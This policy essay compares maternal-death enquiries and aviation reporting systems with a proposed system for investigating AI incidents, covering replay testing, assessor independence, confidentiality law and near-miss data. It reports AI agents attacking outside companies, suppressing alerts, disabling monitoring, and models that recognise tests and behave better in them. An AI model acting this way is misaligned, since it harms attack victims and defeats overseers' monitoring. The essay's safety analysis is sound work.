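Suppose investigators restart a model 100 times from just before an attack, and it attacks in 80 of the runs. They then add an instruction to stay out of outside systems, and it attacks in 20 of another 100 runs. At most 20 of the original 80 attacks would have happened anyway, so the instruction would have prevented at least 60. If the runs faithfully reproduce the original situation, there is at least a three in four chance (60 ÷ 80) that the instruction would have prevented the real attack. That estimate is much more informative than a finding that the instruction "may have made a difference".

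The estimate depends partly on chance, because a model can act differently each time it starts from the same point. When the British institute explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, or 12%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Fifteen runs per condition would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 20%. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 5,000 runs per condition, and some of the most serious failures may be that rare.

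Chance also affects how investigators read the original incident, as Anthropic found when it reran the attack that its research model had stopped. Testing too many changes can mislead investigators too. If they test 20 changes that make no difference, about one will appear to work at the usual 5% significance threshold. They should choose the changes in advance and repeat any promising result with fresh runs.

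The result of a replay also depends on where it starts. A model restarted just before the attack has pages of its earlier reasoning in its context and may carry on as before. If investigators start earlier, the model may never reach the same situation. An assessor should ask for replays from several points, particularly the last one at which a person could have stepped in.

Investigators can rerun only some parts of an incident. They can show a model the methotrexate bottle a thousand times and count how often it recommends the daily dose. But they can't rerun the doctor's decision to sign the prescription or the meeting at which a company decided to restart its tests, and they can't test how a distressed teenager would have responded to a different answer from a chatbot.

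A model may also recognise the replay as a test and behave better than it did in the real incident. Researchers can search its reasoning for signs of suspicion and set those runs aside. The British institute set aside a whole model, GPT-6 Astra, for this reason. But a model might recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning, so a replay in which it still attacks is stronger evidence than one in which it behaves well.

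Finally, the developer may have retired the model, as OpenAI had with the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Testing a newer model can show whether the danger remains, but it reveals little about why the old one acted as it did. Outside websites and tools also change, so investigators usually have to simulate them.

Even a perfect replay may show that a single sentence in the instructions would have prevented an attack, but the panel must still judge whether anyone could have been expected to write that sentence beforehand. Hindsight can influence the choice of what to change, just as it influences a doctor reading old notes.

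### Who could judge an AI company

Most maternal assessors work for the health service, so they are independent only of the hospital involved, because MBRRACE-UK has enough specialists to find assessors from another region. The assessors listed in the 2025 report include three doctors from Nottingham's hospitals, who could review deaths in other regions even while their own trust was under investigation.

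Such a rule would be much harder to apply in AI. Many of the people who best understand advanced models work for a few companies, and others hold shares in those companies, receive research grants from them or hope to work for them. Even METR relied on OpenAI for free access to its models. An enquiry that excluded everyone with a connection to these companies would lose much of the expertise it needed.

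The review could assign roles according to people's ties to AI developers. Engineers from the company involved would explain its systems and run replays, but would not grade the case. Engineers from rival companies could advise on whether a precaution was practical, and the review would record who employs them. The graders should have no current financial tie to any leading developer. They could come from universities, government institutes, computer security firms and organisations that investigate accidents in other industries.

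Many of the skills a panel needs are found outside AI companies. A panel on the methotrexate case would need a pharmacist and a family doctor, one on a chatbot user's suicide would need a psychiatrist, and one on a break-in would need someone who investigates ordinary hacking. One or two specialists in how models behave could join each panel, much as a cardiologist joins the maternal panel when a woman dies of heart disease.

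Unpaid volunteers would be harder to rely on for AI cases. A maternal assessor in Shah and colleagues' study could finish a case in three hours, but METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and still needed AI models to do most of the reading. If an AI case took each assessor two weeks, the maternal enquiry's minimum of 12 cases a year would take almost half the year. Paid staff would have to prepare a shorter file, and assessors would need the right to search the full one, because the choice of extracts can affect the verdict.

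AI models could help staff read the transcripts, but METR's experience suggests that a model from the company under review would be a poor choice. An enquiry could have models from two different developers read each transcript, then ask people to check every transcript where the results differ and a random sample of the others. People would still need to decide the grades, partly because a company is unlikely to accept a harsh verdict from a competitor's product.

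## Blame-free reporting and the law that protects it

Hospitals and developers can hand over their records, but only the people involved can explain why they acted as they did, and they often have reasons to keep quiet. A nurse who gave the wrong dose may fear losing her job or her licence, being sued or, in rare cases, going to prison. Blame-free reporting is meant to overcome that fear. An organisation uses what people report to learn from mistakes, and promises not to use it to punish them.

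A promise of confidentiality is useless if people don't believe it. In 2015 an English jury convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor, of gross negligence manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died in her care. Word spread among doctors that prosecutors had used the notes she had to write, as a trainee, reflecting on her mistakes. Her defence organisation said the jury never saw those notes, but some doctors still said they would stop writing candid ones.

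### Why a pilot reported a mistake

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who wrote the article in CircleID, once flew through a corner of restricted airspace in California. A controller had told him to "remain clear", but another radio call drowned out part of the message and he thought he had clearance to enter. No harm resulted. He reported himself to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, partly because the report went to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, and partly because filing promptly gave him limited immunity.

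America set up the system after a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began collecting the reports in 1976.

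The pilot's name goes on a separate part of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may ring the pilot with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the part with the name on it, stamped with the date, as proof of filing. If the FAA later learns of the violation from another source, such as radar, the pilot can produce that proof. The FAA can still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets these conditions:

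- The pilot reported within 10 days.
- The violation was inadvertent, and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

FAA rules also forbid the agency from using the reports themselves as evidence for a penalty. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names still on them.

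### Custom and the maternal enquiry

The British maternal death enquiry has much weaker legal protection. It has permission to use a woman's notes without her family's consent, but no statute appears to give its papers legal privilege, which would keep them out of court cases and regulators' hands. English courts do not exempt a document from disclosure just because somebody wrote it in confidence, so a judge could in principle order the enquiry to produce a midwife's account of a death.

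In practice, the enquiry relies on customs such as removing names and, for decades, destroying case papers. Lawyers also have little reason to seek its records, since a family suing a hospital can get the notes and the post-mortem report elsewhere. The staff's accounts are the main exception, because they may contain admissions that appear nowhere else.

The custom has lasted because people in power have mostly respected it. An AI enquiry would have no such history to rely on, and its files would be far more useful to litigants, so it would need its protection written into law from the start.

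### Safe space and just culture

English law gives stronger protection to investigations by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which opened in its present form in October 2023 and examines safety problems across the health service. HSSIB can compel people to give evidence, but the law protects what they say, an arrangement known as a "safe space". HSSIB generally may not disclose material it holds for an investigation, and anyone who knowingly does so without permission commits an offence. Courts and professional regulators cannot normally use its final reports to decide whether somebody is liable or unfit to practise.

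The safe space has exceptions. HSSIB can disclose what is necessary to deal with a serious and continuing risk to patients. The High Court can also order disclosure, but it must first weigh the interests of justice against the risk of deterring future witnesses and making care less safe. Coroners must apply to the High Court like anyone else. The original medical notes remain at the hospital, and families and police can ask for them as before.

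The safe space does not cover the separate national programme that investigates individual maternity cases, including some maternal deaths. That programme is part of the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator, and gives families a full report. In July 2025 a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the regulator too. The safe space could continue after such a move, but nervous witnesses might trust it less.

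European aviation law both requires reporting and protects the people who report. Under Regulation 376/2014, which took effect in November 2015, pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report certain events within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities. The regulation requires a just culture, in which people are punished for recklessness and deliberate wrongdoing but not for honest mistakes. An employer may not penalise staff because of what they reported, unless they acted wilfully or showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk. The state must generally not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it knows about only from the report, although national criminal law still applies.

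| Arrangement | Must people report? | What is protected | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK maternal death enquiry | Hospitals are expected to | Accounts and assessments, mostly by custom | Continuing danger, serious misconduct; probably a court order |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | No | The reporter's identity, and the pilot from a fine or suspension | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, late reports |
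| HSSIB's safe space | Witnesses can be compelled | Material held for the investigation | Serious continuing risk; High Court order |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 | Yes, for listed events | Staff, from punishment based on their reports | Wilful misconduct, severe disregard of obvious risk, criminal law |

These aviation arrangements mainly protect individuals. The pilot's immunity doesn't extend to the airline, and Europe's just culture rules largely govern what an airline may do to its staff. An AI company that asks for "aviation-style" immunity for itself is therefore asking for something these rules don't give airlines.

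### Whether protection brings in more reports

The American system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. It has collected more than two million. This growth is not evidence of how much the immunity matters, because immunity was available from the beginning. Over the same period, air traffic has grown, filing has moved online, and airlines' own programmes have begun to pass on reports from their staff.

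Denmark is a better comparison because it changed the law. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers risked punishment if they reported a mistake, and journalists could obtain the reports. A new law then made reports confidential and protected people who filed promptly. In the first year, controllers' reports rose from about 15 to more than 900. But the same law also made it an offence not to report, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the protection rather than the duty to report. Many of the extra reports were also about minor events.

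In Namibia, the committee's promise of anonymity came with hospital visits and better record-keeping, so it is similarly unclear how much anonymity contributed to the rise in reported deaths. Protection probably increases reporting, but there is much less evidence that it makes people safer. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but aircraft also gained better warning systems and crews received better training. Fatal airline accidents are too rare in a country of Denmark's size for a before-and-after comparison to detect an effect.

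### Reviews that broke their own rules

Burkina Faso's national standards for reviewing maternal deaths promise staff "no name, no shame, no blame". *Inadequate programming, insufficient communication and non-compliance with the basic principles* (Congo, Sanon and colleagues, 2017) examined how well seven health districts kept that promise, using audit records and interviews with 73 people. The districts recorded 145 maternal deaths in 2014 and reviewed 46 of them.

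Staff mostly kept the discussions confidential, but anonymity often failed. One case summary mentioned that the only male birth attendant in a zone had been called to help. The meeting's attendance list gave his name and zone, so anyone with both documents could identify him. In another district, the notes were often so incomplete that the team had to explain what it had done, which revealed who had treated the woman.

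In some places, managers phoned or summoned staff who had made mistakes and warned them. A doctor in a managerial post told the researchers that this wasn't blame "as such", only questioning to prevent a repeat, but the staff being questioned may still have felt blamed. Elsewhere, staff applied confidentiality so strictly that one midwife never learned the results of her own hospital's reviews. Participants were supposed to approve a charter setting out the rules, but only one district had a signed copy in its files.

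Dumont, Tourigny and Fournier (2009), in *Improving obstetric care in low-resource settings*, found similar unease at five hospitals in Senegal. Most staff accepted the reviews, but some found them destabilising or even threatening, and interviewees named being made to feel guilty as one of the obstacles. Participants asked the interviewers not to record them, to protect confidentiality. It helped when the head of the maternity unit attended the reviews and moderated.

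Both studies relied heavily on what staff were willing to say about their own workplaces, so they may understate the problem. They concern reviews inside a hospital or district, where people know each other. A safety team at an AI company is in much the same position, so the rules must also restrain its managers.

### Georgia dismisses its committee

Every American state has a committee that reviews maternal deaths. Georgia's had 32 members, including obstetricians, cardiologists and community advocates. Under state law their work was confidential, and they saw only summaries without personal details. They could not share their findings on individual cases even with the hospital or the woman's family.

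In September 2024 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the committee had judged the deaths of Amber Thurman and Candi Miller preventable. The hospital had waited 20 hours to give Thurman a routine procedure to clear infected tissue, soon after the state made performing it a crime in most circumstances. Miller had taken abortion pills at home and died with a lethal mix of painkillers in her body. The medical examiner recorded drug intoxication. The committee considered the wider circumstances, including her family's statement that she had avoided doctors because of the state's abortion ban, and blamed the ban.

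On 8 November the state's health commissioner, Kathleen Toomey, dismissed all the members because an investigation had not found who leaked the reports. She wrote that whoever did it had broken state law and a signed agreement, according to ABC News' *Georgia disbands current maternal mortality committee over leaked abortion information*. The state then invited applications for every seat.

The new committee first met on 21 February 2025, and the state refused to identify its 30 members. The health department had released the previous members' names the summer before, and the law doesn't say that names are secret. But ProPublica later reported that officials now read the law's confidentiality rules as covering names. The old members had just begun identifying deaths from 2023 when the state dismissed them. The department said there would be no delay because its staff had kept preparing cases,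 but a person familiar with the work said the committee could catch up only by meeting every week.

The effects reached other states. The Texas Tribune reported that a leader of the Texas committee reminded members of their confidentiality agreements, and that the committee dropped its request for unredacted files. Texas had already reorganised the committee after a member, Nakeenya Wilson, criticised a delay in publishing its report during an election year. She had to reapply for her seat and lost it.

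Confidentiality normally exists so that staff will talk to reviewers. In Georgia, a breach of confidentiality gave the government grounds to remove reviewers whose findings had embarrassed it. The breach was real, and staff will eventually stop talking to a committee that leaks. But dismissing 32 people because one of them may have talked punishes everyone who kept the promise. It also discourages their successors from reaching findings that someone might want to leak.

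The law had kept the committee's findings from families who wanted them and had no intention of suing a nurse. Miller's sister, Turiya Tomlin-Randall, did not know the committee existed until a reporter contacted her. She called its findings essential for a family to have.

An AI enquiry could face the same pressure if it found that a government's own decision had contributed to an incident. It would need fixed terms for its assessors, a legal right to publish, and rules against leaks. Any penalty for a leak should fall on the person who leaked.

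### What candour can cost an AI company

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in shows that material a company has published can be cited against it in court. Attorney General Rob Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that its internal agents could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. He also cites a research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the suit appears to single it out.

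The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also uses OpenAI's admission to state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored warnings and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. It does not accuse the company of being too candid. A lawyer for another developer could respond to these allegations by advising it to publish more, so that nobody can call it misleading, or to keep fewer written records.

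The financial risk is hard to estimate because it depends on how a court counts violations. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged practices. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person misled. If that were a million people, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants orders that could change how OpenAI tests its models, which may matter more to the company than either sum.

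Other authorities moved quickly too. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, two days before METR published its report on the break-in. The Iowa Attorney General joined a coalition of states that called OpenAI's handling of safety an imminent risk to their residents.

In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, two weeks after announcing an investigation of them, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each 50-page demand covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding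 AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC sent its first subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had also published the most detailed accounts of their incidents. Their candour may not be the reason, because their incidents were among the most serious known and the agency has said that more companies will receive demands. But rivals may still publish less if they think detailed accounts attract subpoenas.

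Private lawsuits can follow an incident within days. Hackers stole user data in November 2025, and by 1 December a Californian had filed a class action against OpenAI and the analytics firm Mixpanel, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025). That was an ordinary data breach, but an AI incident that exposed thousands of people's information could lead to the same kind of suit.

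We can still only guess how disclosing an incident would affect a company's share price. OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately owned when they disclosed their 2026 incidents, and Google and Meta are so large that news of a test gone wrong would hardly move their shares. Selling shares to the public also gives a company a reason to disclose, because investors can sue if its prospectus leaves out something important.

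A company deciding whether to report an incident will compare the cost of reporting with the expected cost of silence. Suppose the incident would cost the company $100 million if outsiders discovered it, and the chance of discovery is 10%. Silence then has an expected cost of $10 million. If reporting would lead to $30 million in legal costs and lost business, the company has a financial reason to say nothing. Legal protection that cut the cost of reporting to $5 million would make reporting cheaper than silence. Audits or penalties that raised the expected cost of silence above $30 million would do the same.

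The comparison with aviation is weakest here. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on the CircleID article, pointed out that controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not the pilot reports anything, whereas the public learned of the AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them. Limited immunity is therefore much less valuable to a company that expects nobody to find out than to a pilot who might be caught anyway.

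### Protection for the person who speaks up

An employee may know about an incident that the company wants to hide. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote at the governor's request, recommended clear protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbor" for outside evaluators, as ways to obtain information that companies do not disclose.

California's SB 53 protects some of these employees. If staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law, their developer may not punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. But an engineer outside those roles, or one who knows about a dangerous prescribing error, may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law,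 which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Britain protects workers in any industry who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Contracts can still discourage people from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it and told those who refused that they could lose their shares. It dropped the practice after a public outcry.

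Whistleblower laws are designed for people who accuse their employer and offer little to someone who needs to admit a mistake. The employee who approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July might be the most useful witness an enquiry could have, but saying "I thought we had fixed it" exposes no wrongdoing by anyone else. An AI enquiry would need a just culture rule that forbids employers to dismiss or demote such people for what they tell the enquiry.

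### The case against immunity

A nurse gains nothing by making a mistake, but a company that skips a precaution may save money or release its product sooner. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a 10% chance of $200 million in harm to other people. The expected harm is $20 million, so the precaution is worth taking. A company has a reason to take it if it must pay for the harm, but if it has immunity, it can save the $10 million and leave others with the risk.

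Under a separate FAA programme, an airline that promptly discloses its own violation and fixes the cause can usually avoid a fine. In 2007 the programme allowed Southwest Airlines to report a danger without stopping it. That March, Southwest disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for days with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor. Inspectors later found cracks in six. After two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, the FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

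Victims also have a claim to the truth. Hugging Face needed to know what the agents had taken, and the parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot will want to read the conversation. Candi Miller's family had no access to the findings of the committee reviewing her death. If an AI enquiry put all its material beyond the reach of the courts, a company could keep its most damaging documents out of court by sending them to the enquiry first.

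Secrecy can also protect people who knew better. Managers in Nottingham had years of warnings, so they did not lack information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI likewise knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway. If he is right, the company needs stronger incentives more than a safe place to talk. A law for AI enquiries should therefore allow for incidents that are not honest mistakes.

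### Protecting the statement but not the facts

A narrower law could address much of this objection by protecting what people tell the enquiry without protecting the facts they describe. An engineer's interview would stay confidential, but logs, messages and warnings that existed before the interview would remain open to courts and regulators, even if the company had sent copies to the enquiry.

For the Hugging Face break-in, the division might look like this:

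| Material | Could a court obtain it? |
|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts and the record of the 4 July outage | Yes |
| Staff messages about restarting the tests | Yes, unless they were seeking legal advice |
| An interview in which the person who approved the restart explains why | No, except in narrow circumstances |
| Assessors' notes and draft grades | No |
| A replay that the enquiry requested | Not the enquiry's copy, but a court could order its own |

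A similar federal law in America, in place since 2005, protects material that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organisation, but not the patient's original records. Some hospitals have tried to extend this protection to other documents, but in 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that a hospital could not use the law to withhold reports of bad outcomes that the state already required it to keep. An AI law should specify in advance that reports required under SB 53 or the EU AI Act remain available to the authorities entitled to see them, even if the enquiry also receives them.

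Keeping the enquiry's questions separate from the regulator's would also help. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the purpose of AI incident reporting remains undefined. A report might help engineers reproduce a failure or provide evidence for a court, which has stricter requirements. If one form has to serve both purposes, the company's lawyers will probably write it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* treats the enforcement of reporting and the anonymity of reporters as separate choices, so a government can compel a company to report while protecting the people who explain what happened.

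The protection should have exceptions for deliberate harm, recklessness and lying to the enquiry. HSSIB's exception for serious and continuing risk could open most interviews to disclosure if it were applied to AI unchanged, because most faults in AI models are continuing risks. The enquiry should be able to warn users and regulators about a fault without handing over the interview that revealed it.

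Under this compromise, a family might never learn what a manager admitted in private. Companies would worry that opposing lawyers could use a published finding to work out which documents to demand, even if they could not quote the finding in court.

Companies may also overestimate the legal risk of candour. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but lawsuits did not surge as hospitals had feared. Those patients received an explanation and sometimes money, which a confidential enquiry cannot give them. A developer that wanted the same result would have to tell the people it had harmed what happened,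 even if it also reported to the enquiry.

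## Learning from near misses

An AI enquiry that studied only serious incidents would probably have too few cases to show whether a precaution was working. As maternal deaths became rarer, British obstetricians faced the same problem, and since 2005 they have also studied women who nearly died. They do this mainly through the UK Obstetric Surveillance System (UKOSS), which the Oxford perinatal unit runs with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists to study rare complications of pregnancy.

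### A monthly question to every maternity unit

Each month UKOSS emails nominated clinicians in every UK hospital with a consultant-led maternity unit. They report how many cases of each condition on a short list the hospital saw in the previous month, entering 0 if there were none. All 198 eligible units took part in 2017 and returned an average of 97% of their monthly reports (O'Connor, Kurinczuk and Knight, 2018, *UKOSS Annual Report 2018*). UKOSS does not need to ask midwife-led units, because they transfer any woman who becomes seriously ill to a consultant-led unit.

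Hospitals usually report 0 cases to UKOSS. A 0 confirms that somebody checked, so UKOSS can include that hospital's births in the denominator. If a hospital sends nothing, it may have had no cases, or the clinician may have been on holiday. Reporting has become patchier since 2017. Of about 190 hospitals listed in UKOSS's *Newsletter 78* (2026), about 140 reported in all six months to February 2026 and six did not report at all.

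When a hospital reports a case, UKOSS sends a form about the woman's risk factors, treatment and outcome, which staff complete from her notes without giving her name. UKOSS also uses the forms to exclude mistaken reports. In the current study of amniotic fluid embolism, a sudden collapse around the time of birth, hospitals had returned 440 forms by the end of March 2026, and 173 of the reports turned out not to be cases. A count based on the first reports would have been about 65% too high.

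### Choosing conditions and comparison women

Any clinician or researcher can propose a condition for UKOSS to study. It should normally affect no more than one in 2,000 women giving birth, so that reporting it does not overburden staff. A study must also meet most of the criteria in UKOSS's *Applications for New Studies*, including that the condition is an important cause of illness or death and that other records exist to check that hospitals have found every case. Researchers must raise the money themselves and publish within two years of the last data. If they miss that deadline, UKOSS can publish the results itself.

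To find out what raises the risk of a complication, researchers need to compare women who had it with women who did not. In many studies, the hospital fills in the same form for the two women who gave birth there just before the woman with the complication. This rule prevents staff from choosing women who seem typical or whose notes are easy to find.

The right comparison group depends on the condition. Uterine rupture, a tear in the womb, mostly happens along the scar of an earlier caesarean, so the comparison women in that study had also had one. UKOSS chose hospitals at random and gave them random days and times from which to select these women (Knight, Acosta and colleagues, *Beyond maternal death*, 2016).

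Their study of amniotic fluid embolism shows how the comparison works. Between 2005 and 2014, UKOSS confirmed 120 cases in about seven million maternities, and 23 of the women died. Doctors had induced labour in 49 of the 120. Among the comparison women, they had induced labour in 908 and not in 2,921. The odds ratio is:

(49 ÷ 71) ÷ (908 ÷ 2,921) = 2.2

Adjusting for other differences between the groups gave an odds ratio of 2.5, with an interval from 1.7 to 3.8. For a condition this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of risks. If induction caused the whole difference, the unadjusted figures would imply about one extra case for every 60,000 inductions. But induction may not be the cause, since doctors often induce labour because they are already worried about the mother or baby.

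### A study that changed instructions within months

UKOSS already had reporters and procedures in place, so its most cited study could begin in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. The study covered 427 pregnant women admitted to hospital with the virus between 1 March and 14 April 2020. About four in five were in the last third of pregnancy or around the time of birth, and 41 needed breathing support.

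The most striking result was that 56% of the women came from ethnic minorities, which account for about a quarter of births in England and Wales. Their rate of admission was therefore nearly four times that of white women:

(56 ÷ 25) ÷ (44 ÷ 75) = 3.8

The NHS asked every maternity unit in England to be readier to examine and admit women from ethnic minorities, to contact them with tailored advice, to discuss vitamins with all pregnant women, and to record each woman's ethnicity and other risk factors. In *Use of evidence from the UK Obstetric Surveillance System in policy*, Tunn and Knight (2026) also found the study cited in evidence to a Japanese committee on vaccine priorities and in Malaysian vaccination guidelines.

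Compliance was uneven. Minutes from one NHS trust show that its maternity safety group first discussed the findings on 18 December 2020, after the 30 November deadline. The speed of the response was also unusual. Tunn and Knight found that policy documents or guidelines had cited 62 of UKOSS's 96 papers, but the median delay before citation was more than four years. Citation counts also cannot show whether fewer women became seriously ill.

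### Reading the notes of women who survived

UKOSS data can show how often a complication happens and who is most at risk, but not whether a particular woman received good care. The maternal death enquiry reviews the care of a small number of survivors. It added them in its 2014 report and found them through UKOSS, according to a tutorial from the World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists (WFSA). According to MBRRACE-UK, an independent advisory group picks a new topic each year for its national relevance and likely impact, and assessors review a sample of cases the same way they review deaths.

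A sample of this size is better for discovering problems than for measuring how common they are. In the 2025 report, assessors thought better care might have changed the outcome for 30% of 33 women. If those women were a random sample of a larger group, the true share in that group could plausibly be from 17% to 47%.

Survivors can also describe what happened to them, including what they tried to tell staff, which reviewers cannot learn from a dead woman's notes. Knight and colleagues interviewed women and their partners, many of whom reported lasting effects on their mental health. Some wanted to talk to the hospital much earlier or later than the standard appointment six weeks after birth.

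Hospitals use checklists to decide which near misses to review internally, and a third of the checklists that researchers examined left out sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At a hospital using one of those checklists, a woman could nearly die of sepsis without prompting a review. An AI company whose monitors look only for a fixed list of failures would likewise miss any failure that isn't on the list.

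### What larger numbers add

For a count of *n* independent events, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 ÷ √*n*, as a share of the count:

| Cases | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±62% |
| 100 | ±20% |
| 1,000 | ±6% |

The formula is only approximate for small numbers. An exact calculation for 10 cases gives a range from 4.8 to 18.4, which extends further above 10 than below it. But more cases still narrow the margin. In the embolism study, the margin is about 41% for the 23 deaths and 18% for all 120 cases.

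An enquiry that reviews 10 disasters a year would need a century to collect 1,000. If near misses were a hundred times as common, as Nair and colleagues estimate for maternity care, it could collect 1,000 near misses in a year. With that many in each of two years, it could distinguish a change of about 9% in the annual number from chance variation.

These margins account only for chance. If near misses have different causes from disasters, collecting more of them narrows the margins but doesn't make near misses better evidence about what causes disasters.

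### Whether near misses share causes with disasters

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers have often taken this to mean that preventing small accidents will prevent large ones.

Some disasters fit the theory well. The TWA crash near Dulles came after a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided crashing, and the attack on Hugging Face followed an outage that other OpenAI agents had caused days earlier. In maternity care, *Determinants of Maternal Near-Miss in Morocco* cites earlier research that found similar characteristics in near misses and deaths.

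There are also clear failures. In March 2005 an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, where the rate of ordinary workplace injuries had been declining. Falls and cut hands come from different hazards than refinery explosions do.

British data allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare women who survived a complication with women who died of it. Kayem, Kurinczuk and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Factors for Progression from Severe Maternal Morbidity to Death*, did this for 476 survivors and 100 deaths:

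| Condition | Deaths per million maternities | Survivors per million maternities | Survivors per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amniotic fluid embolism | 6.8 | 15.8 | 2.3 |
| Stroke before birth | 5.7 | 17.1 | 3.0 |
| Blood clot in the lung before birth | 6.4 | 120 | 19 |
| Acute fatty liver of pregnancy | 0.7 | 48.8 | 70 |
| Eclampsia (fits linked to high blood pressure) | 3.2 | 275 | 86 |

Amniotic fluid embolism killed about twice as many women as eclampsia, but eclampsia had 17 times as many survivors, so a hospital that set its priorities by counting survivors would put eclampsia far ahead. The ratio of near misses to deaths also depends on how well hospitals rescue people and how researchers define a near miss. *When getting there is not enough* (Oladapo, Adetoro and colleagues, 2015), a study of Nigerian public hospitals, counted 998 deaths and 1,451 near misses, fewer than two for every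 death.

Women with the same complication may also differ in ways that affect whether they live. Knight and colleagues compared 135 women who died of direct complications with 1,661 who survived similar ones. Of those who died, 16% had received inadequate antenatal care, compared with 1% of survivors. Anyone who read only the survivors' notes would have found this problem in 18 women and might have dismissed it.

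The role of earlier illness is less clear. Knight and colleagues found existing medical problems in 69% of the women who died and 29% of the survivors, while Kayem and colleagues found them in 22% of both groups. Kayem's earlier analysis had only 40 deaths with this information and covered a different set of complications. Knight's later one used a broad definition that included migraine and eczema. The death enquiry obtains a woman's full notes, while UKOSS uses a short form, so part of the difference may come from better records on the women who died.

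Near misses also overrepresent the mistakes that safeguards are good at catching. Suppose an AI model makes 1,000 dangerous prescribing errors, and pharmacists catch 99% of the 900 obvious ones and half of the 100 subtle ones. Subtle errors then make up about 5% of the near misses but about 85% of the errors that pharmacists miss.

| Type of error | Near misses | Patients who get the wrong dose |
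|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 891 | 9 |
| Subtle | 50 | 50 |

Subtle errors make up 5% of the near misses but 85% of the cases that reach patients. A company that worked through its near misses in order of frequency would fix the obvious errors first and prevent very little harm. Assessors should therefore record what stopped each error from causing harm and how likely it is to do so again. They should also compare near misses with serious incidents of the same kind whenever there are enough of both.

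### Where AI near misses could be found

AI companies already produce much of the raw material, and each source has its own blind spot:

| Source | Example of a near miss | What it would tend to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Production monitors | A filter stops a chatbot's reply encouraging self-harm | Harm that the filter was not designed to recognise |
| Blocked actions | A firewall stops an agent from attacking an outside company | Routes that the firewall does not cover |
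| Internal use | An agent gains administrator access to its developer's systems | Events that staff treat as ordinary faults |
| Pre-release tests | A model attacks a simulated company despite signs that it is real | Situations that testers did not think to create |
| User complaints | A pharmacist reports a dangerous dose | Errors that users do not notice |

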